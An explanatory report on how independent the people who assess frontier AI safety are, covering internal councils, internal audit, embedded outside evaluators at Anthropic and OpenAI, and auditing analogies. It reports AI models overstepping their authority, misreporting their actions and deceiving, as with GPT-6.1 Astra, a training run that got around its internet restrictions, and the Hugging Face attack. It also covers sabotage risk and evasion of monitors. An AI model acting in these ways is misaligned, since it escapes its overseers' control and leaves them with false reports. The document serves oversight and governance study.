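Google DeepMind described two councils in April 2025. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led an AGI Safety Council, which analysed risks from highly capable AI and recommended safety measures. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work, co-chaired it.

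The February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework named these councils, and one at Google, as examples of bodies that could approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. The 2026 framework names no such body, so outsiders cannot tell whether the body that judges a safety case would have its own budget. The 2025 description shows that senior executives led both councils, so neither was clearly separate from management.

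### The bodies measured against I3

In the table, "unclear" means that the company's published policy gives too little detail to judge.

| Body | Advises or decides | Separate management | Separate resources | Separate release authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides, with the chief executive | No, if the officer also leads research | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic's internal reviewers | Advise | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
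| Anthropic's board | Approves policy changes and some Risk Reports | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects some directors and approves some Risk Reports | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees and can halt a release | Mostly | Unclear | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Advise, and may approve | Doubtful | Unclear | Unclear |

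The boards and the Trust come closest to passing, but they are not assessors in the sense of ISO 26262. An assessor spends days reading the evidence and questioning engineers, whereas directors and trustees mostly consider reports from management. The people who do examine the evidence, such as OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's reviewers, work or may work within management. None of these companies clearly has a body that both examines the evidence itself and answers to someone other than the executives who release the model.

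### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and other large companies have a long-established way of getting such information to their boards. The Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors formerly called the three lines of defence, divides the work of managing risk as follows:

- **First line:** the people who make and sell the product, who have the main responsibility for managing its risks. At a frontier developer, these are the research and product teams.
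- **Second line:** specialists who help the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. Safety teams and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fit here.
- **Third line:** internal audit, which examines whether the company's methods of managing risk work. Internal auditors take no part in core operations and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains why the third line, internal audit, needs its own route to the board. Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If internal auditors reported to the chief executive, their criticism of management would reach the board only if management passed it on. The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that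 estimate. For example, if the risk officer reports that a model failed every test of its ability to design a weapon, the auditor might add that the failures are very weak evidence because the testers gave the model too little time.

Schuett wants internal auditors to examine four weaknesses in developers' own evaluations:

1. The developer may never test for an important danger, so auditors should examine how it chooses its tests.
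2. Laboratory results may not predict behaviour in the real world. Auditors could use early results to forecast later ones, and see how well the forecasts hold up.
3. The people who build a model often test it during training, and they want to release it. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge optimistic readings.
4. A model might learn to hide what it can do. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for this directly.

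Auditors would also check that the company follows its own safety framework. A pause is very expensive for a developer, so the staff involved have a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview employees and read documents to find out whether staff are following the framework only for show. Internal audit could also receive confidential warnings from employees, so that an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could alert the board without telling the manager who wants to release it and without leaking secrets.

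Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett concedes that auditors slow decisions down and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses practical questions such as how much technical information the auditors need, whether to use employees or contractors given the need for both secrecy and independence, and how often to audit without slowing the company too much.

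When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that in 2025 most developers' frameworks still did not describe anything like one.

An internal audit department could meet I3 if the board appointed its head, set its budget and protected its staff from retaliation. But it would mainly judge the company's procedures. To replace an outside assessor, it would also have to decide whether the evidence shows that a particular model is safe. The auditors Schuett describes would challenge such decisions but not make them.

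### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relayed The Wall Street Journal's account, OpenAI's safety team had seen the model continue with tasks without asking the user's permission and use external tools when this was unsafe. It also sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

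The model had also become better at persisting when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. She said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users what it had done.

This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and it made the announcement the day before its developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful. The problems were also outside the three categories of danger that the April 2025 framework tracked (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), so OpenAI held the model to a standard beyond the framework's thresholds.

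This case is weaker evidence that internal oversight bodies are independent. Mint and Rai credit the tests and the safety team, and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. The executives may have agreed with the testers from the start, in which case nobody had to overrule anyone. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had disclosed another training incident three days earlier, and California was already investigating it. Stronger evidence of independence would be an internal body blocking a release that the chief executive wanted.

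### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company, OpenAI Group. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It focuses on the July attack on Hugging Face, which Bonta's office called "entirely foreseeable" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

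The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office describes the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

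OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would keep doing so. No court had tested the allegations when Bonta filed the suit.

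If the allegations are true, they are strong evidence against relying on internal bodies. OpenAI had an advisory group and a board committee with considerable powers, and California had accepted internal safety review in its agreement with the company a year earlier. But the suit and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra concern different decisions. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The April 2025 framework concentrated on checks before deployment and generally required safeguards during development only for Critical models. A company could therefore review releases strictly and still run dangerous experiments with too little control. OpenAI now says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external use.

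### Access, speed and conflicts of interest

Internal reviewers have advantages that outsiders would struggle to match. They can read code and training records without negotiating a contract, and ask the engineers what a strange result means. They can also act quickly when something goes wrong during training, whereas an assessor who visited before each release would arrive too late to help. When a model in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's disclosures.

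Insiders can also influence a design before it becomes expensive to change. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July reorganisation by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Functional safety engineers recommend early assessment for a similar reason. However, if a team helps to choose a model's safeguards and later judges whether they are sufficient, it is reviewing its own advice. A developer can avoid this by having one group help with the design and another judge it, but the second group then loses some of the early, direct involvement that Chen wants.

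The first argument against internal bodies is that their members may lose money by recommending that a release be delayed. AI companies commonly pay their employees partly in shares, and ETV Bharat reported in August that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. To take invented figures, if a reviewer owns $5 million of shares and a delay would reduce their value by 4%, recommending it would cost the reviewer $200,000. Giving reviewers a separate department and budget would not remove this conflict of interest. Developers could remove it by adopting the accountants' ban on owning shares in a client and paying internal assessors entirely in cash, though they might find it harder to recruit good ones.

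The shared chief executive is a more direct problem, because the person who most wants a successful launch also has power over the reviewers' careers. Having the reviewers report to the board would help, provided the board also controlled their pay and could protect them from dismissal. Even then, the public would have to trust any promise in the developer's framework that reviewers are free from pressure, because usually only employees would know whether it was true.

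Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit alone independent enough. They define a frontier AI audit as verification by a third party, and want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. They point to the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. Schuett's position is closer to theirs than his paper's title suggests, since he recommends external auditors as a complement to internal audit and expects regulation to become necessary eventually. Brundage and colleagues also want outsiders to examine the developer's internal safety decisions, using governance records and staff interviews. Such an auditor could find out how often OpenAI's leadership had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and what happened to the people who gave it.

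## Outside evaluators admitted by agreement

Frontier developers let outsiders examine their models, mostly under agreements that the developers enter voluntarily. Evaluations range from short tests of a nearly finished model to several months of work inside the company. The agreement sets what the evaluators can see, which largely determines what they can conclude.

### Tests before release

In the oldest arrangement, a developer gives an outside group access to a model shortly before release, and the group tests it with its own methods. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported such tests since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. The group that later became METR tested several early versions of GPT-4, but it could not train them further to bring out hidden abilities. It also never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which was better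 at solving some problems.

METR later corrected people who called this work, and similar work on Anthropic's Claude, an audit, describing the projects as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had signed confidentiality agreements, so it had no right to share its findings with outsiders. Nobody formally expected its results to influence the release.

Testers have since had better access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that outside testers of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of several abilities, including planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which specialises in studying deceptive behaviour by AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with other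 recent OpenAI models.

Outside evaluators' tests, like tests of a public product, are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. They also can't show whether the developer's own tests are sound, whether training rewarded deception, or how the model behaves when the company's staff use it. To find out, an evaluator needs the developer's records and access to the people who wrote them.

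### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic gave METR some of this evidence. The company had argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. METR published its assessment of the argument that October in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

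METR read the full report, a draft of a review by Anthropic's internal critics, samples of data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind a ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. It also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on, but did not publish Anthropic's answers. Its other questions included whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

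METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion on each of the nine routes to sabotage in the report, but only mostly agreed with two of the three general claims behind them. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might pursue a harmful goal almost instinctively, without writing out reasoning that a monitor could catch. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, though it still thought such behaviour unlikely in a model of such limited ability.

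The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers more about the evidence it had removed. METR judged the remaining redactions reasonable and said which ones mattered to its conclusions, so readers had an outside evaluator's assurance that Anthropic wasn't hiding anything embarrassing.

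METR's review came close to what a functional safety assessor does, because METR judged a safety argument instead of only running tests. But METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not be reliable against a developer determined to mislead it. Both models it reviewed were already in use, so the review could not affect their release.

METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports, with varying access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

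### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Investigating an accident is harder than reviewing a finished report, because nobody has yet organised the evidence. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three initially had two days on site, and two more invitations brought the total to six.

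The Hugging Face investigators had six days, longer than an assessor usually spends at a process plant, but they had so much raw material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described these agents as significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team could therefore describe much of what had happened, but its report is weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

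METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

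The evaluators found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose anything it redacted on their own. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they did not verify this.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like that of its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that includes outside evaluation.

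On 22 September OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. The principles include time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible if a finding would help attackers, but it also lets the developer announce the fix together with the problem.

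In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR made its own proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about any redactions or limits on access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its scheme the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It would instead show the evidence to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and reasons. It said evaluators should be experts in testing frontier models and own no shares in the company they evaluate.

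According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, another Reuters report, the scheme has three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August Risk Report on these terms.
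- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have similar rights to publish, and access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment, the problem of making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

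Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside large banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors. Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation.

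The other evaluators have much weaker rights. SecureBio still needs permission to publish, although Anthropic says it may expand these rights after the current review. Accenture's AI business is at an early stage of working with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced its scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It negotiated separate terms with four organisations, each with a different task.

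**Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo divides the question into four claims, which it will test:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

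Apollo will see selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data and behaviour that the monitoring system has flagged. But OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

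Apollo also accepted an attestation rule, which bars it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers ignored a warning during training. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the warning in the records it may see, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and how this limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake, but it gives OpenAI the most control over what Apollo can publish about events that left no written record.

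OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December. It will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, and judge how well they capture such behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them purely internal, and read the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. The staff can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will report what they asked for and what they got. OpenAI approves each member of the team after screening for security risks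 and conflicts of interest.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's controlling foundation will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

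**METR** will look for harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run, and will see versions of the model from different points in training, records of what those versions did, and monitoring data. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this arrangement is less extensive than METR's October proposal. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitoring system.

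**Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help find and correct unwanted behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to helping develop them than to assessing the finished models. If Goodfire later assessed the same models, it would be reviewing its own work.

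### The schemes compared

METR takes part in both schemes, so differences in its access reflect the terms each company agreed to more than the evaluator's competence.

| Question | Anthropic's scheme with METR | OpenAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the assessor? | Anthropic chooses METR, which takes no payment for risk assessments | OpenAI chooses the organisations; METR and Transluce take no payment for this work |
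| Who sets the criteria? | METR, for its own assessments | OpenAI and each evaluator agree the scope; METR sets its priorities within one training run |
| What may the assessor see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, with three exceptions | Selected models, records and, for some evaluators, staff; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who reaches the verdict? | METR on risks and practices; Anthropic on whether to release | Each evaluator on its own topic; OpenAI on whether to release |
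| Can the verdict stop release? | No | No |
| Who may publish it? | METR, with narrow redactions that it may dispute publicly | The evaluators, after redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics mostly welcome the work but say OpenAI's scheme falls short of what Altman promised. In the newsletter essay *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He thinks the scheme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but not the September pledge, which OpenAI did not mention in its announcement. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

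Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can tell an evaluator about problems it never thought to look for. Messages might also reveal doubts that staff left out of a formal safety document. Mother Jones concluded that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce supports its main point by describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

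OpenAI replied that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims. A spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that the company expected to deepen these relationships. The absence of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI already plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. But it doesn't explain why the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge, because "employee-like" already set a standard, and Anthropic had come close to meeting that standard a month earlier.

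Security is a better reason for caution. Developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and an outside organisation gives attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Restrictions on devices and data address these risks. Limits on which employees may describe a problem are harder to justify on security grounds when the evaluator already works on site under confidentiality rules.

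### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Access to staff also depends on whether employees feel safe talking. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, they alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

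Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

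OpenAI denied the allegations. In a statement to The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter essay *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an investigation had confirmed that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

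Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Both accounts may be partly true, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and it announced its embedded scheme about six weeks later. It therefore did not end its relationship with METR, which Balesni had feared it would do.

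Even if OpenAI was justified, employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators unless the rules clearly permit them to speak. A list of approved contacts makes the rules somewhat clearer but excludes everyone else. Private interviews, which METR had requested, would protect employees better because their managers would not know who had said what.

### First publications and remaining control

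OpenAI's scheme was too new to have produced reports by the start of December. Transluce was only beginning its six weeks, and Apollo had most of its four months left. The latest entry in *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, is dated 5 November, before OpenAI announced the scheme.

The list includes two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The first, dated 20 October, covers misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, and the second, dated 5 November, covers the automation of AI research. Anthropic announced METR's new access only five days before the first review, so METR probably did much of that work under its earlier arrangements. The second is presumably the assessment that found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding drew wide attention and led some people to call for new regulation, which shows that an evaluator can put pressure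 on a developer even when it has no power over release.

The embedded schemes provide considerable technical independence. Evaluators who did not build the models examine them with their own methods, and some can see evidence that is unavailable to testers of the public product. METR's position at Anthropic also gives it much of the freedom to publish that most assessors under IEC 61508 lack.

Both developers still choose their evaluators and decide whether to renew the agreements. OpenAI also decides whether to grant each request for more access, whereas the 1997 draft of IEC 61508 entitles an assessor to access all relevant information and everyone involved in the work. If METR reported that a new Claude model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic's executives could release it anyway. The closest link between an outside evaluator and release authority is at OpenAI, where Transluce's unredacted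 findings go to a committee that can halt a release. But Transluce is reviewing the company's tests, and nobody has asked it to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

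## What happens when the assessed company chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose the organisations that now examine their models, and CNA reports that this has led experts to question the evaluators' independence. Anthropic also pays one of them, the consulting company Accenture. Most auditing works this way. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hires its auditor directly. They also ran a randomised experiment to test what happens when someone else hires the auditor, so there is better evidence about appointment and payment than about other parts of independence.

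### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

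The board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, despite strict rules. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had never taken.

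The researchers worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
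- **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants stayed under the ordinary system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under each system.

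Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, with most readings just below it. The colleges found that 59% of readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

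About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board's penalties. The board seldom acted severely against small breaches, but it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

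### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. They think the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for lenient ones even if a central fund paid the fees, and without back-checks, auditors could accept higher fees and do no more work. The bonus probably had its own effect, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment therefore does not show that a central fund alone would make AI evaluators more candid.

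Back-checks would also be harder for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, or give a model the same virology questions, but it has no comparable way to check a judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment also requires enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit evaluators who spend months working inside a developer.

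Auditors in Gujarat invented readings in reports that the board barely read. AI evaluators publish much of their work and have reputations to protect, so any bias is likely to be smaller and less obvious, such as choosing easier tests or resolving doubtful cases in the developer's favour. But concern for reputation may not be enough to prevent bias. Duflo and colleagues argue that recent American history shows it is not, even in markets with only a few large audit firms.

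The experiment is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt the auditors' reports, even when the auditors are certified and must rotate between clients. It doesn't show that this has happened to any AI evaluator. It also suggests that honest reports change a company's behaviour mainly when someone is likely to act on them. No outside evaluator of frontier models can stop a release.

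### Financial auditing after Enron

American legislators took a different approach to financial auditors. They let companies keep paying their auditors but restricted other ties between the two. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for consulting and other work, so it risked losing a lot of income if it challenged the accounts.

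Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This private non-profit body decides who may audit listed companies, investigates and fines auditors, and inspects samples of their work. The inspections are the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks. Listed companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee.

The act moved the hiring of the auditor from a company's executives to a committee of independent directors. It barred auditors from selling services such as bookkeeping and financial system design to the companies they audit. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief had worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms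 at set intervals, but Congress did not require this.

Other rules limit how much an auditor may depend on one client. In Britain, a firm may not audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's fee income, and the limit for other clients is 15%. The international accountants' code sets a 15% threshold for listed companies. An auditor above that threshold must adopt safeguards such as an outside review, and must normally resign eventually.

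A specialist AI evaluator would struggle to meet these limits. If all its income came from frontier developers in equal shares, it would need at least seven clients to keep each to 15%, and ten to keep each to 10%. Only twelve companies had published frameworks at METR's last count, so the evaluator would need most of them as clients.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic. They would attack its models to find weaknesses, test its safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

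Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models. In December 2025, the two companies announced a business group devoted to Claude, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and joint products for banks, healthcare companies and public agencies. Anthropic said that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use its programming tool, Claude Code, in its largest deployment so far. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for hospitals, its report would hurt a product that its parent company, Accenture, was helping to sell to them.

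A limit on fees would not cover this conflict. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture the whole $1 billion in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Restricting the assessor's other business with the company, as Sarbanes-Oxley does for auditors, would address the conflict more directly. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Having both partnerships gives Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but more reason to want customers to trust both.

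On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the signatories set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, they should have no other significant business with it, and its payment should not depend on its findings.

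Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Neither company has suggested that its payment depends on its findings, and the signatories' minimum conditions allow a developer to pay a fixed fee. The Gujarat experiment suggests that allowing fixed fees may be too lenient, because an evaluator hoping for another contract has a reason to please the client even if its current fee is fixed.

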